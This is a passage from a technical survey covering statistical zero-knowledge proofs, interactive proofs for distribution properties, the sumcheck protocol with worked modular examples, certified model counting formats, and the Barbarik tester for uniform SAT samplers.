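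Suppose the verifier plays four copies of the one-sample protocol at once and reveals all its random bits at the end. Each circuit takes 100 random bits, so with the coins the verifier uses 404. In a real conversation, the verifier's messages contribute 404 bits of entropy in total, because the prover can't anticipate any of its random bits. In the simulated records, there are two cases:

- If P and Q have no outcomes in common, the answers add nothing to what the samples already show, and the verifier's messages still contribute 404 bits.
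- If P and Q are identical, the samples don't reveal the four coins, but the simulator's answers do. When the verifier reveals its random bits, four of them are no longer new, so its messages contribute only 400.

The shortfall is zero for the true claim and four bits for the false one. In general, it is close to zero for a true claim. For a false claim, it is at least log₂(1/s) bits if the simulator always writes accepting records, where s is a lying prover's highest probability of success. With s = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 3.3 bits.

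To build X, the parties take one independent simulated record for each of the verifier's messages and cut it off just after that message. To build Y, they cut the records off just before those messages and add uniformly random bits, two fewer than the number of random bits the verifier uses. The entropy of Y minus that of X is then the shortfall minus two. In the example, X has two more bits of entropy than Y if the claim is true, and two fewer if it is false.

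Goldreich and Vadhan showed that Entropy Difference is itself in SZK by giving a public-coin zero-knowledge proof for it, using two hashing protocols by Tatsuaki Okamoto. Every problem in SZK therefore has such a proof.

Swapping X and Y turns every "yes" pair into a "no" pair and vice versa. To prove that a claim is false, the parties therefore convert it into a pair of circuits, swap them, and use the same proof. So SZK is closed under complement, meaning that if a problem is in the class, so is the problem with the answers reversed. Okamoto had already proved this, but Goldreich and Vadhan say that very few researchers fully understood his proof that public coins are enough.

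The swap works because the problem compares two circuits. Berman and colleagues cite a result by Lovett and Zhang about comparing a single circuit's entropy with a threshold. It shows that no efficient method that can only run the circuit, without examining its gates, can produce a new circuit that has low entropy exactly when the original has high entropy.

### Converting between distance and entropy

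Statistical Difference is also complete for SZK. Polarization followed by the one-sample protocol shows that it is in SZK, and a reduction from Entropy Difference shows that it is SZK-hard. Sahai and Vadhan point out that every problem in SZK therefore has a proof in which the prover sends a single bit and a lying prover succeeds about half the time.

Converting distance into entropy is the easier direction. The verifier flips a fair coin B and draws an outcome from P or Q depending on the result. The farther apart P and Q are, the more accurately B can be guessed from the outcome. At distance 2/3 or more, the uncertainty about B given the outcome is at most 0.650 bits, and at distance 1/3 or less, it is at least 0.667 bits. The verifier then builds two circuits. The first outputs B and the outcome. The second outputs an outcome drawn the same way and an independent biased bit whose entropy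 is halfway between 0.650 and 0.667 bits. The second circuit therefore has more entropy if P and Q are far apart and less if they are close. The difference is at least about 0.008 bits, and because entropy adds across independent copies, 121 copies of each circuit give a difference of more than one bit.

Converting entropy into distance requires the circuits' random inputs. Suppose X and Y each take 100 random bits, and each circuit's possible outcomes are equally likely. Suppose also that X has 60 bits of entropy and Y has 50.

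1. Draw a random input r and compute x = X(r). Someone who sees x still has 100 − 60 = 40 bits of uncertainty about r.
2. Draw y from Y independently, which brings the uncertainty about r and y together to 90 bits.
3. Hash r and y to a 100-bit string. It can take only about 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so it is far from uniform.

If the entropies of X and Y were swapped, the total would be 50 + 60 = 110 bits and the hash would be nearly uniform. So one new circuit outputs x, the hash function and the hash, and the other outputs x, the hash function and 100 uniform bits. The two output distributions are far apart if X has more entropy than Y and close if X has less. When the outcomes of X or Y aren't equally likely, the parties first combine many independent runs of each circuit, so that nearly all the probability falls on outcomes of similar probability.

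Together, these conversions can reverse a distance. Starting from any two circuits, the parties convert distance to entropy, swap the pair, and convert back. If the original distributions were close, the new ones are far apart, so the parties can use the one-sample protocol to verify that the originals were close.

### When the verifier has only samples

The one-sample protocol doesn't need circuits. To verify that a distribution D is far from uniform, the verifier compares D with the uniform distribution, which it can sample on its own. With the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 used earlier, it needs 100 rounds and about 50 draws from D, whatever N is. Without a prover, it would need on the order of N/log N draws.

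The simulation argument shows that verifying uniformity takes order √N draws, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a distribution is far from uniform. Many distributions satisfy that claim, and a verifier who doesn't know which one it has can't work out how an honest prover would answer.

Canonne and colleagues extended the method to other claims that something is *not* the case, such as a seller's claim that two attributes in a dataset are not independent. The verifier draws two records and combines the first attribute of one with the second attribute of the other, so that the attributes in the mixed record are independent. The prover must then distinguish mixed records from real ones. If the real data are within distance ε of having independent attributes, they are within 3ε of the mixed records, so a lying prover can do little better than guess.

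A similar protocol verifies that D is far from a whole class of distributions, if the class is easy to learn. For example, a distribution is monotone if its probabilities never increase along an ordered list of outcomes. To check a claim that D is far from monotone, the verifier first runs an algorithm that learns monotone distributions from a number of samples that grows only with log N. If the learned distribution isn't close to monotone, D can't be either, and the verifier accepts. Otherwise, the verifier sends the learned distribution to the prover, who must show that D is far from it. Verifying the opposite claim, that D is close to monotone, still takes order √N samples, because the uniform distribution is monotone.

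The difference between verifying uniformity and verifying non-uniformity also shows that the conversion from entropy to distance depends on having circuits. Canonne and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Suppose some procedure converts Entropy Difference into Statistical Difference using only t samples from the distributions.
2. The conversion in the other direction needs only a constant number of samples, and swapping needs none.
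3. By combining these, a verifier could take samples from D and the uniform distribution and produce samples from a new pair, which is far apart when D is uniform and close when D is far from uniform.
4. The prover could then show that D is uniform by running the one-sample protocol on the new pair, and the verifier would need only order t samples.
5. Verifying uniformity takes order √N samples, so t must be at least of order √N. For outcomes of n bits, this is 2^(n/2).

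For 100-bit outcomes (n = 100), 2^(n/2) is about 10¹⁵. A verifier who has the circuits needs a number of runs only polynomial in n and the number of input bits. Canonne and colleagues ask for the weakest form of access that would keep Statistical Difference complete for SZK. Samples that come with their probabilities might be enough.

### Zero knowledge for a dataset

The protocols that verify a bucket histogram reveal it to the verifier, which a company selling a dataset may not want. Canonne and colleagues define zero knowledge for claims about distributions. The simulator gets samples from D but no description of it, and it may use at most a constant times as many samples as the verifier. If the claim is true, the simulator's output must be close to everything an honest verifier sees, including the verifier's own coins and samples. The definition doesn't limit the simulator's computing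 time, but it has to limit the samples, because with enough of them the simulator could learn D.

Repeating the basic protocol doesn't satisfy this definition. If D is at distance 0.9 from uniform, an honest prover is wrong 5% of the time, and if the distance is 1, it is never wrong. The simulator isn't given the distance, so it can't match the prover's error rate, and the discrepancy grows with each round.

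The verifier can fix this by first polarizing D and the uniform distribution, since the XOR and repetition steps need only samples. An honest prover then almost never makes a mistake, so a simulator that always fills in the correct answer is almost exactly right. This privacy requires many more samples. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3, 25 rounds of the basic protocol keep both kinds of error to about 3% and use about 13 draws from D. The polarized version achieves this in five rounds, but each round takes 2,400 draws, about half of them from D, for a total of about 6,000 draws from D. Neither total depends on N, so the advantage over testing without a prover still grows with the size of the domain.

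The guarantee covers only honest verifiers. In the basic protocol, a dishonest buyer could send a particular person's record and learn whether it is more common in the dataset than it would be under uniform sampling. Goldreich and Vadhan's result about dishonest verifiers applies to circuits, and it is not known whether a similar conversion exists for samples.

### Two provers with separate data

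A buyer may also want to know whether two sellers have different data. Each seller knows its own distribution but not the other's, so neither can say which one makes a given outcome more likely. Canonne and colleagues describe a protocol in which the verifier combines their answers:

1. The verifier flips a secret coin, draws an outcome from one seller's distribution, and sends it to both.
2. Each seller replies with the approximate probability of that outcome in its own data.
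3. The verifier picks the seller who reported the higher probability and checks whether the outcome came from that seller's data.

The sellers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate during the protocol. Even if they could, and both knew both distributions, they would see only the outcome, so step 3 would still pick the right seller with probability at most (1+d)/2. Honest sellers nearly reach this bound, with a small loss from rounding, and repeating the protocol a constant number of times gives a reliable result.

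Each seller also wants to keep its data private from the other. If the verifier asked one seller for a probability and passed the answer to the other, the second seller would learn about its competitor's data. In the protocol above, each seller sees only the outcomes. Canonne and colleagues formalize this privacy requirement with another simulator, which must reproduce what one seller sees using that seller's distribution and the same sample access as the verifier.

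The buyer learns something from this protocol because it receives both probabilities. If the two datasets have no outcomes in common, the sellers can instead say which dataset each outcome came from. An honest seller knows this from its own data alone, and the buyer can predict every answer, so the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge for an honest buyer. It is not known whether two sellers with overlapping datasets can prove that their data are far apart without revealing anything else to the buyer.

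## Proving exact counts and output probabilities with the sumcheck protocol

The probability that a circuit produces a given output is the number of inputs that lead to that output divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of random input bits. A verifier that holds the circuit can check this count exactly with the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. The hashing protocols for set sizes verify such a count only to within some percentage. The sumcheck protocol detects an error of one as reliably as a much larger error.

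### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Two formulas can differ on just one of 2ⁿ inputs, and random tests would almost never find that input. Polynomials are easier to tell apart. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, have the same value at no more than d points. The protocol therefore replaces the formula with a polynomial that has the same values whenever every variable is 0 or 1. Complexity theorists call this step arithmetization. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the replacements are:

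| Logic | Arithmetic | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a | It swaps 0 and 1 |
| a AND b | ab | The product is 1 only if both are 1 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | The sum alone would be 2 when both are 1 |

Take the formula "(x OR y) AND (NOT y OR z)". The first part becomes x + y − xy. The second becomes (1−y) + z − (1−y)z, which simplifies to 1 − y + yz. The whole formula is their product:

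P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

Four of the eight inputs satisfy this formula: the two with x = 1 and y = 0, and the two with y = 1 and z = 1. Adding up P over all eight inputs therefore gives 4, and the output probability is 4/8.

The parties do all their arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The possible remainders form a finite field F with |F| elements. The prime must be larger than 2ⁿ so that no two possible counts have the same remainder. For three variables, 17 is large enough. The variables can then take any value from 0 to 16, although only 0 and 1 have a meaning in the formula.

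### The protocol round by round

The prover claims that P adds up to some total T over all 0/1 inputs.

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up P over all 0/1 values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial g in that one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g has degree at most d and that g(0) + g(1) = T.
3. The verifier picks a random element r of the field and sends it. From now on the first variable has the value r, and the claimed total is g(r).
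4. The parties repeat these steps for each of the other variables.
5. When every variable has a value, the verifier calculates P at that point itself and compares the result with the last claimed total.

In the example, an honest prover claims a total of 4. P equals x when y = 0 and z when y = 1, so summing it over the four 0/1 assignments to y and z gives the first message, 2x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Suppose the verifier picks x = 5. The new claim is that P(5, y, z) adds up to 2·5 + 1 = 11 over the same four assignments.

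Suppose a lying prover claims a total of 5. If it sends the true polynomial, the verifier rejects at once, because 1 + 3 isn't 5. The prover therefore has to send a different polynomial, such as 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4. The table shows both provers with the same random numbers, with all arithmetic modulo 17.

| Round | Honest message | Lying message | Random choice | Honest value | Lying value |
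|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 1 | 3x + 1 | x = 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 4y² + 4y + 10 | 6y² + 9y + 9 | y = 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 13z + 14 | 15z + 12 | z = 2 | 6 | 8 |

Every false message passes the check in step 2. In the second round, for example, the values at 0 and 1 are 9 and 7, which add up to the 16 that the prover needs. The verifier catches the lie in step 5, because P(5, 3, 2) is −7 × 4 = −28, which is 6 modulo 17, not 8.

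### The error bound

Suppose the claim at the start of a round is false. The true polynomial would fail the check, so the prover must send a different one. These two polynomials agree on at most d elements of the field, so the verifier's random choice makes the next claim true with probability at most d/|F|. Otherwise the next claim is false as well, and the prover has the same problem in the next round. A claim that is still false at the end fails the verifier's own calculation. The prover can escape only through a lucky random choice in one of the n rounds, which has probability at most

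nd/|F|.

In the example, this bound is 3 × 2/17, or about 35%. The lying prover in the table would have escaped detection if x had been 0, y had been 2 or 4, or z had been 1. A prover that lies this way in every round escapes detection about 22% of the time. With 100 variables, degree 50 and a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

For a formula that is an AND of clauses, d is at most the largest number of clauses that contain the same variable. The verifier reads n short polynomials and evaluates the formula's polynomial once, so it does little work even when 2ⁿ is very large.

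The verifier has no secrets, but it must not reveal a random number before the prover has sent the polynomial for that round. If the prover had known that x would be 5, it could have sent the constant polynomial 11. This passes the first check, because 11 + 11 = 22, which leaves remainder 5 modulo 17. It also equals the true polynomial at x = 5, so every later claim would be true.

### Circuits with intermediate wires

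A circuit can use the output of one gate in many places. If we write the circuit as a single polynomial, each AND gate can double the degree, so the polynomial for a circuit 30 gates deep could have a degree of about a billion. The error bound would then be useless without a much larger field, and the prover's messages would be far too long.

One solution is to give every wire its own variable. If w is the output of an AND gate with inputs x and y, the expression

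wxy + (1 − w)(1 − xy)

is 1 when w has the correct value and 0 when it doesn't. The parties multiply these expressions for all the gates, and multiply again by the variable for the output wire. Each circuit input determines the value of every wire, so exactly one setting of the wires contributes to the total for each input, and the count doesn't change. If no wire feeds more than two gates, the degree in each variable is at most 3. The price is one extra round per gate, and the prover may have many more terms to add up.

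Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, keep the degree low without adding variables. The title refers to Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, they replace every higher power of a variable with its first power after each gate with two inputs. For the example formula, this gives x − xy + yz.

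A reduced polynomial is linear in each variable, so its value halfway between 0 and 1 is the average of its values at 0 and 1. Its value with every variable set to 1/2 is therefore the average over all 2ⁿ inputs, which is the circuit's output probability. In the example, this value is 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The finite field has an element that acts as 1/2. Modulo 17, it is 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves remainder 1.

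The prover's claim is now about the value of one polynomial at one point, and the verifier works back from the output to the inputs:

- At an AND gate, the prover states the values of the two incoming wires at the same point, and the verifier checks that their product is the claimed value.
- To check that a reduction in x was correct, the verifier asks for the unreduced polynomial in x, which has degree at most 2. It checks that the straight line through this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 gives the claimed value, and then picks a new random x.
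- If a wire feeds several gates, the verifier may have several claims about it at different points. It uses more random choices to merge them into one.
- At the inputs, the verifier knows the correct values and compares them with the claims.

Each random choice fails to expose a lying prover with probability at most 2/|F|, and there are at most 2n such choices per circuit node. The total error probability is therefore at most 4n/|F| times the number of nodes. For 50 inputs and 10,000 nodes, with arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this is less than one in a trillion.

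### Amplitudes of quantum circuits

A quantum circuit gives each outcome an amplitude, which may be negative, and the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. Circuits built from Toffoli and Hadamard gates can simulate any quantum circuit. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. A Hadamard gate turns a 0 or a 1 into an equal combination of both, so the computation splits into two branches. Each branch's amplitude is multiplied by 1/√2, or by −1/√2 if the bit is 1 both before and after the gate.

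A path is one choice of branch at every Hadamard gate. Suppose the circuit has h Hadamard gates, and A paths with a plus sign and B paths with a minus sign lead to an outcome. That outcome has amplitude (A − B)/2^(h/2) and probability (A − B)²/2^h.

For example, two qubits start at 0 and each pass through a Hadamard gate. A third gate flips the sign if both bits are 1, and then each qubit passes through another Hadamard gate. The outcome 00 has four paths, one for each pair of bits a and b in the middle of the circuit. Only the path with a = b = 1 has a minus sign, so the signed sum is 3 − 1 = 2. The amplitude is 2/2² = 1/2, and the probability of 00 is 1/4.

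The sumcheck protocol can verify the signed sum, because the sign is also a polynomial. For 0/1 values, 1 − 2ab is −1 when both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. In the example the prover claims that this polynomial adds up to 2, and the exchange is short:

1. The prover sends 2 − 2a, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 0. The verifier picks a = 5, so the next total must be −8.
2. The prover sends 1 − 10b, whose values are 1 and −9. The verifier picks b = 3, which gives −29.
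3. The verifier calculates 1 − 2·5·3 = −29 and accepts.

The verifier then squares the verified sum and divides by 2⁴. For a larger circuit, the parties multiply together one sign factor per Hadamard gate and the expressions that check the Toffoli gates and the final bits. An amplitude has absolute value at most 1, so A − B lies between −2^(h/2) and 2^(h/2), and the prime only has to be larger than 2 · 2^(h/2).

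A claim may also cover many outcomes, such as "the first qubit is 1 with probability 0.3". The parties then sum over pairs of paths that end in the same outcome, where each pair contributes the product of its two signs. This squares each amplitude and adds the results in one calculation, but it doubles the number of path variables.

A quantum computer can't act as the honest prover just by running the circuit, because each run produces one outcome, not a probability. To test whether a device samples from the circuit's distribution, which is a separate problem, experimenters use cross-entropy benchmarking.

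### What the honest prover has to compute

In the first round, a straightforward prover evaluates the polynomial at about (d+1)·2ⁿ⁻¹ points, and the number halves in each later round. With degree 2 and 30 variables, the total is about three billion evaluations, which is feasible. With 100 variables, the total is about 4 × 10³⁰.

Even a better protocol could not make the honest prover run in polynomial time in general. The prover's first message contains the exact count, and exact counting is #P-hard, so a polynomial-time prover would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm could also decide whether a given formula has a solution. The same applies to quantum circuits, because a signed sum over paths can encode an ordinary count.

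The prover's running time is exponential because the claim covers 2ⁿ inputs that nobody has listed. The prover can be efficient if the claim is about one large computation on known data. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) describe proofs in which a server convinces a client that it ran a computation correctly. The server runs in polynomial time, and the client runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input.

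Their protocol needs a circuit whose gates form layers, with each gate adding or multiplying two values from the layer below. It uses one sumcheck per layer:

1. The parties number the gates in each layer in binary and extend the layer's list of values to a polynomial in the bits of the gate's number.
2. The value of this polynomial at any point is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, where a pair counts only if some gate combines its values. For a layer of 1,024 gates, the sum has 20 variables.
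3. The sumcheck protocol reduces the claim about this sum to claims about the lower layer's polynomial at two points, and the verifier merges these into a claim about one point.
4. The parties continue down to the input layer, where the verifier calculates the value itself.

The prover now sums terms over the gates one layer at a time, so its work depends on the size of the circuit. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, and the wiring must be regular enough for the verifier to evaluate it without looking at every gate.

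This protocol can certify that a small circuit outputs 1 on exactly 307 of 1,000,000 listed inputs. The parties build a large circuit that runs the small one on every listed input and adds up the answers. The addition takes only about 20 extra layers. The verifier reads the list once, without running the small circuit on each input. To count over all 2ⁿ inputs, the same construction gives a layered circuit more than 2ⁿ gates wide. The verifier still has little to do, but the prover's work is exponential again.

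### Interactive proofs inside a solver

Programs that count solutions often finish quickly on formulas with hundreds of variables because they use the formula's structure instead of trying every input. A prover that adds up 2ⁿ terms would lose this advantage. Couillard and colleagues avoided this problem for solvers that use binary decision diagrams.

A decision diagram tests one variable at a time and merges identical parts. For the example formula, it can test y first, then x if y is 0 and z if y is 1. The corresponding polynomial is (1 − y)x + yz. A program can evaluate the polynomial at any field values in one pass through the diagram, so the prover's work depends on the diagram's size rather than 2ⁿ.

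The prover also needs polynomials with only some of the higher powers removed. Couillard and colleagues showed that the solver produces these anyway when it combines two diagrams. If it combines them one level at a time, each intermediate diagram represents one of the polynomials that the verifier will ask about. Answering the verifier then takes the prover at most n times as long as the solver takes to find the result. Their program, blic, removes this factor of n by caching.

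In one set of tests, blic took about 2.8 times as long to act as the prover as to compute the answer. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 96 of 172 problems, while a leading solver that produced no certificates solved 98. The table compares blic on a domino game with PGBDDQ, a solver that also uses decision diagrams but writes a conventional proof.

| Board size | blic: solving and proving | blic: data exchanged | blic: verifier's time | PGBDDQ: solving and proving | PGBDDQ: proof size | PGBDDQ: checking time |
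|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 1.2 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.7 s | 8.5 MiB | 3.8 s |
| 25 | 1.6 s | 24 MiB | 0.14 s | 261 s | 567 MiB | 239 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 132 MiB | 0.95 s | 4,864 s | 7,465 MiB | 5,141 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and use a text format, which explains part of the difference. The error probability in this experiment was at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and repeating the verification would reduce it.

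The tests used yes-or-no questions about formulas with "for every" and "there is", so they give little evidence of how blic performs on large counts. Blic works modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, so it can't yet certify a count above that. A verifier could avoid this limit by first asking for the count and then choosing a random prime, since a wrong count is unlikely to have the right remainder modulo that prime. The bigger restriction is that decision diagrams become too large for many formulas. Couillard and colleagues left open whether the faster methods in modern SAT solvers can work with an interactive proof.

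### Written certificates for exact counts

The usual evidence for an exact count is a file that anyone can check without interaction. *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026) describes one such format, MICE, which Fichte, Hecher and Roland introduced in 2022. Each line gives a formula, values for some of its variables, and the number of solutions with those values. Rules combine these lines into new ones. For the example formula, one line records two solutions with y = 0, another records two with y = 1, and a third records their sum, four.

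*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes the CPOG format, in which a certificate contains a graph of AND and OR nodes. The branches of an AND node must share no variables, so the checker can multiply the fractions of inputs that satisfy them. The branches of an OR node can never be true together, so the checker can add their fractions. The example formula becomes "(NOT y AND x) OR (y AND z)", and the fraction of inputs that satisfy it is ½·½ + ½·½ = ½, or four of eight.

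The rest of the certificate proves that the graph and the formula have the same solutions. One part shows that every solution of the formula satisfies the graph, so the count isn't too low, and the other shows that every solution of the graph satisfies the formula, so the count isn't too high. With only the second part, the graph's count is still a certified lower bound.

Bryant and colleagues tested the method on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The program D4 converted 123 of them into suitable graphs within 4,000 seconds each. They fully verified 111 of these and obtained lower bounds for seven more. Producing the evidence and checking it with a fast checker written in C typically took 12.5 times as long as running D4, and some proof files were larger than 150 GB. A second checker, which they proved correct in Lean, was typically 3.5 times slower on all but the smallest problems.

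Bryant and colleagues also compared CPOG with two earlier formats. On 75 problems that both could handle, CPOG was typically 7.7 times faster than MICE, which has to repeat its reasoning wherever the graph reuses a part. The CD4 format was typically 7.8 times faster than CPOG, but its checker was flawed because it used a rule from SAT solving that lets a proof add a clause as long as the formula still has some solution. For example, the formula "x₁ OR x₃" has six solutions over three variables, and the rule allows the extra clause "x₂ OR NOT x₃", which leaves four. They confirmed that a faulty or malicious counter could use this flaw to get a wrong count accepted, and fixed it by requiring a stricter rule that never removes solutions.

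In October 2026, Fichte and Szeider reported turning certificates for 96 of the same 180 formulas into Lean theorems. Their checks took about a quarter as long as the verified CPOG checker, and the largest certificate was 33.9 GB. Producing a certificate now often takes longer than checking it. For the Latin squares of order 8, counting took about 10 hours of computing time, producing the certificates took 135 hours, and checking them took 90 hours.

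These certificates can also establish a quantum amplitude, because A and B are ordinary counts. A single weighted count would be more convenient, but Bryant and colleagues' method doesn't allow a variable's two weights to add up to zero, as 1 and −1 do. Fichte and Szeider haven't yet extended their theorems to weighted counts.

*On Proof Systems for #QBF* proves that, for formulas with "for every", a written certificate that starts by listing every case for the "for every" variables has length exponential in the number of those variables. The paper gives a version of MICE that handles these variables step by step, which can avoid the exponential length on some formulas. The verifier in Couillard and colleagues' protocol runs in polynomial time for all such formulas, although the prover may not.

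### Choosing between the two forms of evidence

The formula for Latin squares of order 8 has 512 variables, one for each combination of cell and symbol, and each variable appears in about 24 clauses. In a plain sumcheck, the prover would send 512 polynomials of degree about 24. With a prime just above 2⁵¹², these polynomials would take up less than a megabyte, compared with 7.9 terabytes for the certificates. But a straightforward prover would have to add up about 2⁵¹² terms, while the certificates exist because a solver found the answer with less computation. Sumcheck makes sense when the prover has a method, such as decision diagrams, that can also evaluate the polynomials at random field values.

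Anyone can check a written certificate at any time, but an ordinary sumcheck convinces only the verifier who chose the random numbers. Its record proves nothing to others, because a prover who knew the numbers in advance could have written a convincing record of a false claim. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this limitation, but only under a cryptographic assumption.

A written certificate has no error probability, but the checker can still be wrong. One of the seven wrong counts Fichte and Szeider found in the unverified CPOG checker was 313,344 too low, out of about 8.3 × 10¹⁸. The counter had given the right number, but the checker mishandled the arithmetic on very large numbers. A sumcheck verifier also has to do its arithmetic correctly, but Couillard and colleagues' implementation of the protocol is only about 400 lines long, which makes it much easier to inspect than a solver.

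## Testing whether a SAT sampler is close to uniform

A model counter computes how many solutions a Boolean formula has, while a SAT sampler returns some of them at random. The sampler is uniform if every solution has the same probability. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy et al., 2025) gives the example of JHipster, a software tool with 45 options and 26,256 valid configurations. A formula describes which combinations of options are valid, and a tester who can't try them all can use a sampler to pick 1,000. If all 1,000 work and the sampler is uniform, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the configurations are faulty. This bound fails if the sampler rarely returns the faulty ones. Hardware designers also use samplers to generate valid inputs for simulated circuits.

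A program that can count solutions can also sample them exactly. The formula "(x OR y) AND (NOT y OR z)" has four solutions, and x is true in three of them. An exact sampler makes x true with probability 3/4, then counts again with x fixed to set the next variable. But counting is slow for many large formulas, so fast samplers take shortcuts. The simplest is to toss a fair coin for each variable in turn and fill in whatever the formula then forces. If x is false, y and z must be true, so one of the four solutions appears half the time.

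Practical samplers use more elaborate shortcuts. QuickSampler makes random changes to solutions it has already found. STS (SearchTreeSampler) extends many partial solutions at once and keeps a random subset when there are too many. Neither comes with a proof that its output is close to uniform. UniGen, which divides up the solutions with random hash constraints as ApproxMC does, comes with one but is much slower than the other two samplers. Zeyen and colleagues also point out that a proof covers the algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain bugs.

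### Why counting repeats fails for 2⁶⁰ solutions

Suppose a formula has 2⁶⁰ solutions and a sampler returns only half of them, and the tester doesn't know which half. The tester needs to see repeated solutions to detect the problem, but the chance of even one repeat in 10,000 draws is less than one in ten billion.

The usual test needs √N draws, which is about a billion here. *Designing Samplers is Easy* (Golia, Soos and colleagues, 2021) reports that UniGen3 took about 2,150 seconds to draw 1,000 solutions of one formula. At that speed, a billion draws would take about 70 years.

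### How Barbarik compares two solutions

Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, avoid this limit with a program named Barbarik. It imitates pairwise conditional sampling by changing the formula:

1. Barbarik draws one solution, s, from the sampler under test and another, t, from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. It rewrites the formula so that s and t are the only solutions left for the original variables.
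3. It runs the tested sampler on the new formula many times and counts how often s appears.
4. It rejects if this share is too far from one half. Otherwise, it repeats the process with new pairs and accepts if they all pass.

For example, a biased sampler might give half of the N solutions probability 1.5/N each and the other half 0.5/N. The chance that s comes from the favored half and t from the other is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. On such a pair, the sampler should return s 75% of the time. Suppose the tester runs the sampler 100 times on each of ten pairs and rejects it if s appears at least 63 times for any pair. This test catches the biased sampler about 99% of the time and wrongly rejects a uniform one about 6% of the time. It takes 1,000 runs on rewritten formulas, whether N is a thousand or 2⁶⁰.

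A sampler can also be far from uniform because a few solutions are much too likely. Barbarik therefore tests for several degrees of bias. Large biases may affect few solutions, so it checks more pairs to detect them, but each pair needs fewer runs.

Barbarik rewrites the formula by requiring the original variables to match either s or t. It also adds new variables, constrained so that s and t each extend to the same number of solutions. For instance, "a AND (b OR (c AND d))" has exactly five solutions. If s and t can each be combined with any of these five, the new formula has ten solutions, and a uniform sampler still returns s half the time. The extra solutions also let Barbarik test samplers that avoid returning the same solution twice. Barbarik chooses some of the constraints at random, which makes it harder to build a sampler that is uniform only on the rewritten formulas.

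### Guarantees and results

The user sets a tolerance ε, an intolerance η and an error probability δ. Barbarik accepts with probability at least 1−δ if, on every formula, the sampler gives each solution a probability between 1−ε and 1+ε times the uniform probability. It rejects with probability at least 1−δ if the sampler's total variation distance from uniform on the tested formula is at least η/2. This second guarantee holds only under an assumption about how the sampler handles the rewritten formula. The threshold is η/2 because Chakraborty and Meel measure η on a scale that is twice the total variation distance. The number of samples is of order 1/(η−ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of solutions.

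Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas, some with about 2⁹⁰ solutions. They set ε to 0.6, η to 0.9 and δ to 0.1. Barbarik accepted UniGen2 on all 101 formulas, using 1,729,750 samples for each. It rejected STS and QuickSampler on all 101, using only about 250 samples each time. Standard statistical tests in an earlier study couldn't distinguish the three samplers, even with tens of thousands of samples from each.

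With these settings, the test is guaranteed to reject a sampler only if its distance from uniform is 0.45 or more. A sampler that never returned 40% of the solutions but was uniform over the rest would be at distance 0.4, so the test might not reject it.

The trusted sampler can be slow, because the tester needs it only for the test. Chakraborty and Meel used SPUR, which is built on a model counter. If SPUR were biased, Barbarik would still accept a uniform sampler, since that sampler would return s and t equally often however SPUR had chosen t. But Barbarik might fail to detect a bad sampler if that sampler and SPUR both undersampled the same solutions, because those solutions would rarely appear in a pair.

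### Does the sampler treat the rewritten formula in the same way?

Barbarik tests how the sampler chooses between s and t on a rewritten formula, not on the original. Under what Chakraborty and Meel call the non-adversarial sampler assumption, the sampler returns s and t on the rewritten formula with the same probabilities as on the original, given that it returns one of the two. If it returns s three times as often as t on the original formula, it must also do so on the rewritten one.

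A sampler could easily violate it. Its code could check for the added condition, return s and t equally often when it is present, and favor some solutions on all other formulas. Barbarik would then accept the sampler. The violation could also be accidental. A developer might have a sampler list all the solutions and pick one uniformly when there are fewer than 10,000, but use a biased shortcut otherwise. The rewritten formulas in a later version of Barbarik have 8,190 solutions, so this sampler would pass every test.

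Without an assumption of this kind, the tester again needs on the order of √N samples. If a sampler is uniform on every rewritten formula, running it on those formulas gives no information about its bias on the original, so the tester can rely only on samples from the original. Golia and colleagues therefore call the assumption a practical necessity.

An acceptance is evidence about the original formula only if the assumption holds. A rejection doesn't depend on the assumption in the same way, because Barbarik returns the rewritten formula on which it found the bias, and a developer can run the sampler on that formula again to confirm the result. The bias shows that there is at least one formula on which the sampler isn't close to uniform.

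*On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) renamed the assumption "subquery consistency". Meel and colleagues argue that it is plausible because restricting a formula is a basic operation, and they cite Barbarik's many rejections as weak evidence for it. But these rejections show only that some samplers remain biased on rewritten formulas, not that the bias is the same as on the originals. Meel and colleagues say that nobody knows how to test whether a sampler satisfies the assumption.

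### A sampler designed to pass the test

Golia and colleagues used Barbarik to design a new sampler, CMSGen. It is a modified SAT solver that repeatedly picks a random variable, gives it a random value and sets any other variables whose values are then forced. It restarts its search after every 100 conflicts. Golia and colleagues chose settings like this one by running Barbarik, counting how often it rejected the sampler, and adjusting them.

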